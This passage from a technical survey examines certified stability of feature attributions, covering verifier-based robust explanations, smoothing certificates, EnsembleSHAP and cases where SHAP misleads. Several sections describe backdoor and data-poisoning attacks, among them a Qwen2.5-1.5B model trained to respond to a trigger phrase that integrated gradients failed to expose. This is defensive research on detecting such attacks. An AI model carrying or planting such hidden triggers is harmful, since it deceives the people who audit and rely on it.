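The order of the features considerably affects the size of the explanation. For a 20-neuron network on the traffic signs, De Palma and colleagues obtained explanations of 352 pixels on average with their own ordering and 737 with an older ordering. Two users with different orderings can therefore get very different explanations for the same input and network. For each feature, FaVeX calculates how small the classifier's margin could become if only that feature varied, and it frees the features with the largest remaining margins first. In the three-feature example, these margins are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.15, so it frees features 2 and 3 first and finds the smaller explanation, $\{1\}$.

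On larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time. The standard procedure then adds the feature being checked to the explanation, which is sound but makes the explanation larger than necessary. For a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons and $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, the explanations averaged 452 of the 784 pixels after four hours per image. The verifier found no counterexamples, so it is unclear how many of these pixels are necessary for the guarantee.

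De Palma and colleagues therefore propose "verifier-optimal" explanations. If a verifier call times out, they label the feature "unknown" and leave it free in later calls, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same network and images, this version took 74 minutes per image, found counterexamples for 207 pixels and left another 249 unknown. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the time from seven hours to under two. These are averages over only three images, and the network was trained in a way that makes it easier to verify.

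The paper treats features with counterexamples as more important than unknown ones, but its own nine-feature example casts doubt on this. In a small network trained on breast-cancer data, the verifier times out on feature 7. The standard procedure adds feature 7 to the explanation and then proves that feature 8 can vary along with features 1 to 5. The new procedure leaves feature 7 free, so the verifier finds a counterexample for feature 8, and the procedure labels feature 8 important. The explanation therefore contains a feature that the same verifier can prove unnecessary, and the formal definition of a verifier-optimal explanation rules this out. The guarantee for the free features is still sound, but the importance labels can depend on which verifier calls time out.

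FAME avoids the choice of order by freeing many features at once. It uses linear bound propagation to calculate how much each feature could reduce the margin, and frees a set of features only if their losses add up to no more than the margin. The losses have to be added up because features that can safely vary alone may not be safe together. In the three-feature example, each feature can safely vary alone, but together they can lower the score to 3.6. The margin here is 0.25 and the losses are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the largest set that FAME can free is $\{2, 3\}$. With more than two classes, the losses must stay within the margin over every rival class.

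In a real network, the bounds overstate the losses, and if they are very loose, FAME cannot free any features. Boumazouza and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting how many features can change at once and tightening the bounds step by step. They report the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. These explanations are minimal only relative to the bounds, so a truly minimal explanation may be smaller. Boumazouza and colleagues estimate the difference in size by searching for counterexamples.

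### Revealing more of the input

Another kind of guarantee concerns the features that SHAP or another method ranks highest. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, set all other features to zero and examine how the prediction changes when some of them are restored. In one example, a vision transformer recognises a goldfish from the highest-ranked 25% of the image patches, but classifies it as an axolotl when one more patch is visible.

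A selected set is hard-stable with radius $r$ if revealing any $r$ or fewer further features leaves the class unchanged. Xue and colleagues guarantee this by changing the model. Their multiplicative smoothing averages the model's output over random masks that keep each feature with probability $\lambda$ and set it to zero otherwise. Revealing a feature makes no difference under the masks that remove it anyway, so it can change the average probability of a class by at most $\lambda$. Each revealed feature can therefore reduce the gap between the two most likely classes by at most $2\lambda$, which gives

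$$r = \frac{\text{gap}}{2\lambda} .$$

With $\lambda = 1/8$ and a gap of 0.6, $r$ is 2.4, so the guarantee covers two features. The gap never exceeds 1, so the guarantee can cover even one feature only if $\lambda$ is at most 1/2.

Unlike Gaussian smoothing of saliency maps, this method needs no random sampling. The proof uses only the probability of keeping each feature, so the masks don't have to keep or drop features independently. Xue and colleagues assign each feature a position on a circle with 64 steps. Each mask keeps the features in an arc that covers a share $\lambda$ of the circle. The arc has only 64 possible positions, so evaluating the model 64 times gives the exact average.

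The certified radii are small. Xue and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into 64 patches, so the largest possible radius at $\lambda = 1/8$ is four patches, or 6% of the image. A smaller $\lambda$ allows larger radii but makes the model less accurate, especially ResNet-50. In tests on 250 images, the radii that withstood an attack often covered up to half the image, which suggests the certificates are conservative. SHAP tended to need fewer features than the gradient to reach a radius of 1, but Xue and colleagues do not consider the difference decisive.

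Hard stability gives no information about the SHAP values of a changed input, because the input stays fixed and only the mask changes. In the small decision tree, the set $\{1\}$ is stable on both sides of the jump in the SHAP values, because the output is 1 whether or not feature 2 is visible.

With multiplicative smoothing, adding a feature to a coalition changes the smoothed model's output by at most $\lambda$, so with a baseline of zeros, every SHAP value lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. A score can then differ by at most $2\lambda$ between any two inputs, or 0.25 for $\lambda = 1/8$. This limit is too loose to show that a ranking is stable, because the average of 64 scores that add up to at most 1 is no more than 0.016.

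### Estimating stability by sampling

Soft stability, which *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* introduces, replaces the worst case with a share. The stability rate $\tau_r$ is the probability that revealing a random choice of up to $r$ further features leaves the class unchanged. Anyone who can run the model can estimate it by trying random additions. To be within $\eta$ of the true rate with probability $1 - \delta$, it is enough to try

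$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\eta^2}$$

additions. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 evaluations, however many features there are, and the model needs no smoothing.

Fewer samples are needed if every sampled addition preserves the class. After 299 successes, one can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the possible additions change the class. The paper calls this certifying hard stability, but it is a weaker result. In the paper's experiments, an image has 196 patches and the explanation selects 49, which leaves 529,544 ways to reveal up to three more. About 5,300 of these could change the class without exceeding the 1% limit. For very small radii, checking every case would give a true certificate for the original model and would take 148 evaluations for $r = 1$ and 10,879 for $r = 2$.

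The stability rate can also be high even when a single feature can change the class by itself. If one patch changed the class whenever it was added, $\tau_3$ would still be 98%, because few random additions of up to three patches include it. This matters little if the extra patches are random context, but an attacker who could choose the patches would add that one.

On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, selections based on LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those based on gradients, and all methods did better than random selection. For RoBERTa, a language model tested on tweets, the methods hardly differed. The estimates remained informative for much larger additions than multiplicative smoothing can certify. Mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 1/2, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. The paper also proves that smoothing changes a certain lower bound on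 the rate from $1 - c$ to $1 - \lambda c$.

The stability rate does not limit changes in SHAP values either, since it too describes how one input behaves under different masks.

### EnsembleSHAP and attacks that hide altered features

Most of the attacks so far keep the prediction and change the explanation. An explanation-preserving attack does the opposite. For example, an attacker might replace a few words in a film review so that a classifier mistakes praise for criticism, while the explanation still highlights words the attacker didn't change. Wang and Jia's EnsembleSHAP can guarantee that at least some of the altered words are among the highest-scoring ones.

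The method works for classifiers that take a vote. A base model classifies many random subsets of $k$ of the $d$ features, with the rest masked, and the most common label wins. The score of feature $i$ for the winning label $\hat y$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\bigl(\text{a subset votes for } \hat y \mid \text{it contains } i\bigr).$$

The scores add up to the label's share of the vote. They take about 0.03 seconds to compute because the classifier has already collected the votes. Estimating Shapley values for the whole ensemble could take over a million evaluations of the base model, with 1,000 subsets for each of 1,000 altered inputs.

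Wang and Jia prove that their scores rank features in the same order as the Shapley values of the vote share, provided that coalitions smaller than $k$ count as random guesses. The signs can still differ. Suppose there are three features and two labels, and the subsets $\{1, 2\}$ and $\{1, 3\}$ vote for the winning label while $\{2, 3\}$ votes against it. The EnsembleSHAP scores are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but the Shapley values are 7/18, −1/9 and −1/9. EnsembleSHAP scores are never negative, so they cannot indicate that features 2 and 3 count against the label.

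The guarantee works because an attacker can change only the votes of subsets that contain an altered feature. Consider a text of 100 words, subsets of 20 words and a vote of 55% to 45%, with the same split among the subsets that contain any given word. To change the result by altering one word, the attacker must switch at least 5% of all votes. The altered word appears in 20% of the subsets, so the new label's share among them must rise by at least 25 percentage points, from 45% to 70%. Any other word shares 19% of its subsets with the altered one, so the new label's share among that word's subsets can rise by at most 19 points, to 64%. The altered word must therefore rank first for the new label.

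With a vote of 52% to 48%, the attacker needs to switch only 2% of the votes. The altered word's share is then guaranteed to rise by only 10 points, while another word's could rise by up to 19, so this argument no longer guarantees that the altered word ranks first. In general, the theorem gives a minimum number of altered features that will be among the top $e$ after any attack that alters at most $T$ features and changes the predicted label. Wang and Jia found that this certified minimum, as a share of $T$, increases with $e$ and decreases with $T$. They estimated the votes from 10,000 random subsets, so the guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

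Wang and Jia also tested the scores against actual attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that certain trigger words later cause a wrong label. EnsembleSHAP's top five words included 97.5% of the trigger words on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), 92.9% on AG News and 89.2% on IMDb (longer film reviews), where the figure for Shapley values was 49.1%. When an attacker instead replaced words in IMDb reviews, deleting the 10% of words ranked highest by EnsembleSHAP changed the label in 98% of cases, compared with 84.5% for Shapley values. These comparisons favour EnsembleSHAP, because the errors to be explained were the ensemble's, but Wang and Jia computed the Shapley values for the base model to save time.

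This certificate relies on the altered features' scores rising when the label changes, so it does not imply that scores are stable, and it does not apply to attacks that leave the label unchanged. The same counting does give a limited stability result. In the 100-word example, altering one word changes at most 19% of the votes behind any other word's score. If the shares for two unaltered words differ by more than 39 percentage points, their order cannot change, and neither can the order of their Shapley values for the ensemble. No such limit applies to the altered word's own score. An attacker who slightly changes every pixel of an image affects every subset, so no feature's score has a limit in that case.

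### Sets or graded scores

Robust explanations have a practical advantage over SHAP values because a single counterexample can refute them. An explanation is wrong if any input within the budget keeps the features in $E$ but gets a different class. A SHAP value of 0.4 implies nothing so specific about any one changed input. A robust explanation also needs no baseline or background data, because the free features vary around their actual values. The masked sets of Xue and colleagues lack this second advantage, since setting a feature to zero is a choice of baseline. Some researchers also dispute that SHAP values measure relevance at all.

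But many users want to know how much each feature contributed, and a set can mislead them about this. In the three-feature example with a baseline of zeros, the SHAP values are $(2, 1, 1)$, yet $\{2, 3\}$ is a valid minimal explanation that leaves out the feature with the largest contribution. The certificate shows only that features outside the set can vary within the budget without changing the class, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as irrelevant. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, all three features can vary at once and the explanation is empty, but the applicant's score still depends on all of them. At the other extreme, an explanation with 452 pixels may be correct but is of little use to someone who wants to know where to look.

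Verifiers can also provide graded information. The margins that FaVeX uses to order the features are proven lower bounds on how safe the prediction remains when each feature varies alone. In the example, feature 1 has a margin of 0.05 and features 2 and 3 each have a margin of 0.15, which shows that the decision is more sensitive to feature 1. These margins ignore joint effects and depend on $\varepsilon$, so they cannot replace SHAP values for a lender who must explain how much an applicant's income counted. An engineer who wants to know whether changes to an image's background could alter its class gets a more direct answer from a robust explanation than from any set of scores.

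## Stable attributions that mislead

A method that returns the scores $(1, 0)$ for every input and every model would pass any stability test, even for a model that ignores the first feature. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) uses a constant explanation of this kind as an example of stability without fidelity, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that minimising sensitivity alone leads to it. Gradients and SHAP values depend on the model, so their stability certificates do not hold automatically. But SHAP values can be exact and provably stable and still mislead readers about what decides a prediction.

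### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, construct a family of such models with two features between 0 and 2. For any constant $\alpha > 0$, their function can be rearranged as

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 + (x_1 - 1)\,k(x_1, x_2),$$

where $k$ depends on the region:

| | $x_2 \le 1$ | $x_2 \ge 1$ |
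|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \le 1$ | $1$ | $1 + 28\alpha(x_2 - 1)$ |
| $x_1 \ge 1$ | $1 + 4\alpha$ | $1 + 4\alpha(2 - x_2)$ |

The input to explain is $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. When $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 for every value of $x_2$. Since $k$ is always positive, any other value of $x_1$ changes the output. The set $\{1\}$ is therefore the only minimal set of features that guarantees the output. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not.

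The SHAP values rank them the other way round. Both features are independent and uniformly distributed, so marginal and conditional removal agree. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the average outputs are:

| Features present | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| feature 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 1.5 |
| both | 1 |

These give

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.5) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.5 .$$

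Fixing $x_1$ at 1 raises the average output when $x_2$ is unknown, because it rules out very low outputs such as −14 at $(0, 2)$. When $x_2$ is known to be 1, fixing $x_1$ lowers the average, because it rules out high outputs such as 4 at $(2, 1)$. The function is designed so that the two effects cancel exactly.

The function is Lipschitz continuous, with a constant of about 20.5 for $\alpha = 1/2$. Requiring a smaller constant would not help, because dividing the function by 20.5 reduces the constant to 1 but divides both SHAP values by the same amount, so feature 1 still scores zero and feature 2 does not. A Lipschitz condition limits how fast the average outputs can change, but does not prevent them from cancelling. Létoffé and colleagues also sketch a version that can be differentiated as many times as desired, so requiring smoothness would not help either.

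A stability certificate makes this attribution more misleading. If each feature changes by at most 0.001, the argument of Lin and colleagues guarantees that neither SHAP value moves by more than 0.06, so feature 2 provably stays in first place. Direct calculation shows that even for changes of up to 0.01, the score of feature 1 stays between −0.03 and 0.05 and that of feature 2 between 0.48 and 0.52. The certificate is correct, but it would be wrong to take it as evidence that feature 2 decides the output.

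### Average contribution and logical relevance

In SHAP's defence, it measures a feature's average contribution, and the average contribution of feature 1 is zero. Sarpong and Commey argue that which of two attributions is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. The critics' verdict does depend on a definition. In a later overview, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) call scores misleading unless the features that score zero are exactly the irrelevant ones, a condition SHAP was never designed to meet.

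This reply defends the calculation better than the way people use it. A loan applicant who sees a score of zero for income will probably conclude that income made no difference. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also lists misleading importance scores among the known limitations of Shapley values.

The example is also specific to one value function. With baseline removal and a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the four outputs are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the SHAP values are $(1, 0)$, which agrees with logical relevance. Létoffé and colleagues likewise blame the value function rather than the Shapley formula. Their replacement value function sets $v(S) = 1$ if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise, which gives corrected scores of $(1, 0)$ at $(1, 1)$.

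These corrected scores are less stable than the ones they replace. At $(0.99, 1)$, raising $x_2$ to 2 lowers the output from 0.99 to 0.85. If a change of more than 0.1 counts as a different output, $x_1$ alone no longer guarantees the result. Both features are then necessary, and the corrected scores are $(0.5, 0.5)$. The ordinary SHAP values move only from $(0, 0.5)$ to about $(-0.03, 0.52)$. A value function limited to 0 and 1 can only change in jumps, so the corrected scores have no Lipschitz constant unless they are constant.

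They are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no fast method can always give zero to exactly the irrelevant features unless P = NP. For complex models, nuSHAP avoids this by checking only a sample of inputs and counting a set of features as sufficient if no sampled input contradicts it. Létoffé and colleagues compared its top five features with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the highest ranks. The average similarity was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and 0.00 on handwritten digits. The two definitions can therefore lead to very different rankings, though the comparison does not show which ranking is more useful.

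No one knows how often SHAP gives a decisive feature a score near zero. The 2024 paper proves that yes-or-no functions where this happens exist for arbitrarily many features, but it does not show how common they are among trained models.

### A robust prediction with an unstable gradient

Certifying the prediction does not fill the gap, because a prediction can be robust while its gradient is not. Take

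$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.001\,\sin(1000\,x_2),$$

and suppose a model accepts an applicant when $f$ is positive. At $(1, 0)$ the output is 1. If both features may change by up to 0.5, the output is still at least 0.499, so the acceptance is certified for a large perturbation set. But the gradient is $(1, \cos(1000\,x_2))$. It is $(1, 1)$ at $x_2 = 0$ and $(1, -1)$ at $x_2 = 0.00314$, so a tiny change reverses the sign of the second score. The ripple is too small to affect the decision but steep enough to dominate the derivative. With a baseline of zeros, the SHAP values are $(x_1,\ 0.001\sin(1000\,x_2))$, which hardly change.

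Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana (2025), in *TriGuard*, looked for this mismatch in trained image classifiers. Across fifteen combinations of network and dataset, they found no correlation between a network's error rate under attack and what they call attribution drift. They conclude that verified models can still have unstable explanations, but the evidence is weak. Their main "formal verification" test only checks whether an attack fails to find a counterexample, and just one of the fifteen networks passed the stricter test with certified bounds. Attribution drift compares integrated gradients for the same image under two baselines, an all-black image and a blurred one, so it does not measure what happens when the input changes.

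### The separation theorem of Shakhovska and colleagues

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) makes a more general argument about prediction-side certificates, which it defines as any quantities that depend only on the inputs, true labels and model outputs in the certification data. Two examples are accuracy and conformal coverage, which is the share of cases in which the true label falls within a set of predicted labels calibrated to contain it 90% of the time.

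One theorem compares two models that differ only in their weight on a feature $v$, which is zero throughout the certification data. The clean model ignores $v$, while the compromised model adds $Wv$ to its score. The two models therefore give identical outputs on the certification data and receive identical prediction-side certificates, but the compromised model can fail once $v$ becomes nonzero after deployment.

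To detect the difference, the study uses a profile $\varphi$ of how sensitive the model is to each feature, and compares it with a reference profile $\varphi_0$:

$$S = 1 - \cos(\varphi, \varphi_0), \qquad F = 1 - S .$$

Here $S$ is stability drift and $F$ is fidelity. In a synthetic test with $W = 8$, both models had 82.4% accuracy and 88.2% coverage on the certification data. The compromised model's fidelity was 0.19 instead of 1, and its accuracy fell to 40.9% when the dormant feature became active.

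The proof is simple and correct, but several of the conclusions go beyond it. Because $F$ is defined as $1 - S$, it measures resemblance to a reference model, not faithfulness. The compromised model's gradient is perfectly faithful, since it correctly shows a large weight on $v$. A biased model would have a fidelity of 1 if its own profile were the reference.

Shakhovska and colleagues also list certified adversarial robustness among the guarantees that cannot detect the compromise. This is wrong for a verifier that lets every feature vary within a box. If $v$ may range from −0.1 to 0.1, the compromised model's score can move by an extra 0.8, so the two models get different bounds. An auditor could also compare the two models' outputs at $v = 1$, without access to weights or gradients. The theorem shows that the certification data are insufficient to detect the compromise, but not that predictions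 in general are.

Some explanations cannot detect the dormant feature either. If $v$ is zero in both the input and the background data, replacing it changes nothing, so its SHAP value is zero in both models. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros also miss it. Shakhovska and colleagues report this limit of their method in an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model they had trained to respond to a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded 99% of the time when a fifth of the examples in one class contained the phrase, but integrated gradients on clean text did not reveal it.

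### What the stress tests measured

The main experiments use 30,066 messages from Telegram channels about the war in Ukraine. A linear classifier predicts which messages people will forward most. The combined certificate requires coverage of at least 88% and a drift $S$ of at most 0.20.

Training on 300 messages instead of 4,000 raised $S$ from 0.13 to 0.33, while coverage on messages from January, the training month, stayed above 90%. For a model trained on 2,400 messages, coverage fell from 93% on January messages to 82% on May messages, while $S$ did not change. $S$ could not have changed between months, because the experiment evaluated the same January model each time and the profile depends only on the model. Its constancy is therefore not evidence that the two certificates detect independent failures, as the paper claims. The increase in $S$ with less training data is real, but it shows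 that models trained on few examples differ from the reference. Each model's own attributions were exact to within rounding error.

In the most interesting test, an attacker adds a rare phrase to some of the highly forwarded training messages, then uses that phrase to make other messages look popular:

| Share of highly forwarded messages altered | Accuracy | Coverage | Drift $S$ | Attack success |
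|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 90% | 0.10 | 28% |
| 15% | 75% | 89% | 0.11 | 66% |
| 35% | 79% | 90% | 0.12 | 77% |
| 60% | 82% | 89% | 0.15 | 84% |
| 80% | 89% | 90% | 0.18 | 88% |

Shakhovska and colleagues emphasise that drift correlates with attack success at 0.79, while accuracy improves and coverage stays the same. But drift never reaches the limit of 0.20, so their own explanation certificate would have approved all these models. The first 15% of altered messages more than doubled the attack's success and barely moved $S$. The features whose attributions grew most did point to the planted phrase, so a person who inspected the profile might have noticed the attack.

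### Does more stability mean less faithfulness?

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones. But in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that a model's robustness determines how robust its explanations are, so a robust model already gives robust explanations. If the model isn't robust, smoothing makes the explanation more robust but can make it less faithful, which they prove for SmoothGrad.

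Whether smoothing reduces faithfulness depends on the size of the changes that the attribution should predict. In the ripple example, averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 changes it from $(1, 1)$ at $x_2 = 0$ to almost exactly $(1, 0)$. If $x_2$ rises by 0.0001, the original gradient correctly predicts a rise of 0.0001 in the output, while the smoothed gradient predicts almost no change. If $x_2$ rises by 0.1, the output falls by 0.0005, so the smoothed gradient is far more accurate than the original, which predicts a rise of 0.1.

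This helps explain why published results seem to conflict. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) measures fidelity as closeness to the original gradient map and finds that smoothing can reduce it, as expected, because smoothing is meant to change the map. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) smooths by taking something close to the median of many noisy attribution maps. This slightly lowers some standard faithfulness scores but clearly raises scores that also account for noisy inputs.

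Too little stability can also signal poor faithfulness. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures how badly an attribution predicts the effect of chosen perturbations, taking the worst case over nearby inputs. It proves that this error cannot be small if the attribution varies much more than the model does. An attribution should therefore vary roughly as much as the behaviour it describes. For a linear model, the gradient is constant and is both perfectly stable and perfectly faithful, so the two properties need not conflict.

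Changing the model's training instead of smoothing the explanation has given mixed results. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* offers a first theoretical argument that adversarial robustness can improve the fidelity of gradients. Bhusal and colleagues report that blurring feature maps during adversarial training did not lower faithfulness on a test that removes highly ranked pixels. The 65 participants in their study also rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and trustworthy, though people can find a map convincing even when it is not faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods that steer networks away from shortcuts and found that one of them could make networks more robust to changes in the shortcut while lowering the fidelity of their explanations. The paper concludes that fidelity has to be measured separately.

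Comparisons between differently trained networks have a further weakness, because each network's attribution describes a different function. A higher faithfulness score may only mean that the new network is simpler and so easier to describe. The evidence suggests that training for stability can improve faithfulness but does not do so reliably.

### Changes that an ε-ball leaves out

Even when an attribution is faithful and certified, the guarantee holds only within the perturbation set. The usual set, every input within $\varepsilon$ of the original, is often a poor match for the changes users care about. If a handwritten digit moves one pixel to the right, some pixels change from black to white. Covering that shift would require an $\varepsilon$ equal to the full brightness range, and the set would then contain every possible image. A good saliency map should also move with the digit, so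 an unchanged attribution would be the wrong goal.

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Data-Driven Explanations Robust Against Out-of-Distribution Data?* that explanations can become unreliable on data from a different distribution, even if the predictions remain correct. A hospital that buys a new scanner faces this kind of change, and a certificate that covers changes of a fraction of a brightness level gives little assurance against it.

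Attributions can also vary when a model is retrained. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) trained the same network from four random starting points and compared the 25% of words ranked highest for each version. For the baseline method, an average of 36% of the words selected for either of two versions were selected for both. A training method that combines robustness with guidance from explanations raised this to 49%. A certificate for one fixed network does not cover variation from retraining, though an auditor who checks a lender's model every year may care more about that than about the effects of tiny changes to an applicant's data.

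For tabular data, the perturbation set can also be too large. Suppose a medical record contains the same blood pressure in two units. A box around the record includes points where the two values are inconsistent, so verification may fail because of patients who cannot exist. Using a single $\varepsilon$ for all features is arbitrary too, since it treats a patient's age as being as uncertain as a blood-pressure reading.

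An ε-ball is a good choice for modeling sensor noise or an attacker who can make only small changes. For the medical record, each feature could have its own range, such as a few units of measurement error for blood pressure and none for age. Bound propagation already accepts boxes with different widths, so this requires knowledge of how the measurements vary but no new theory.
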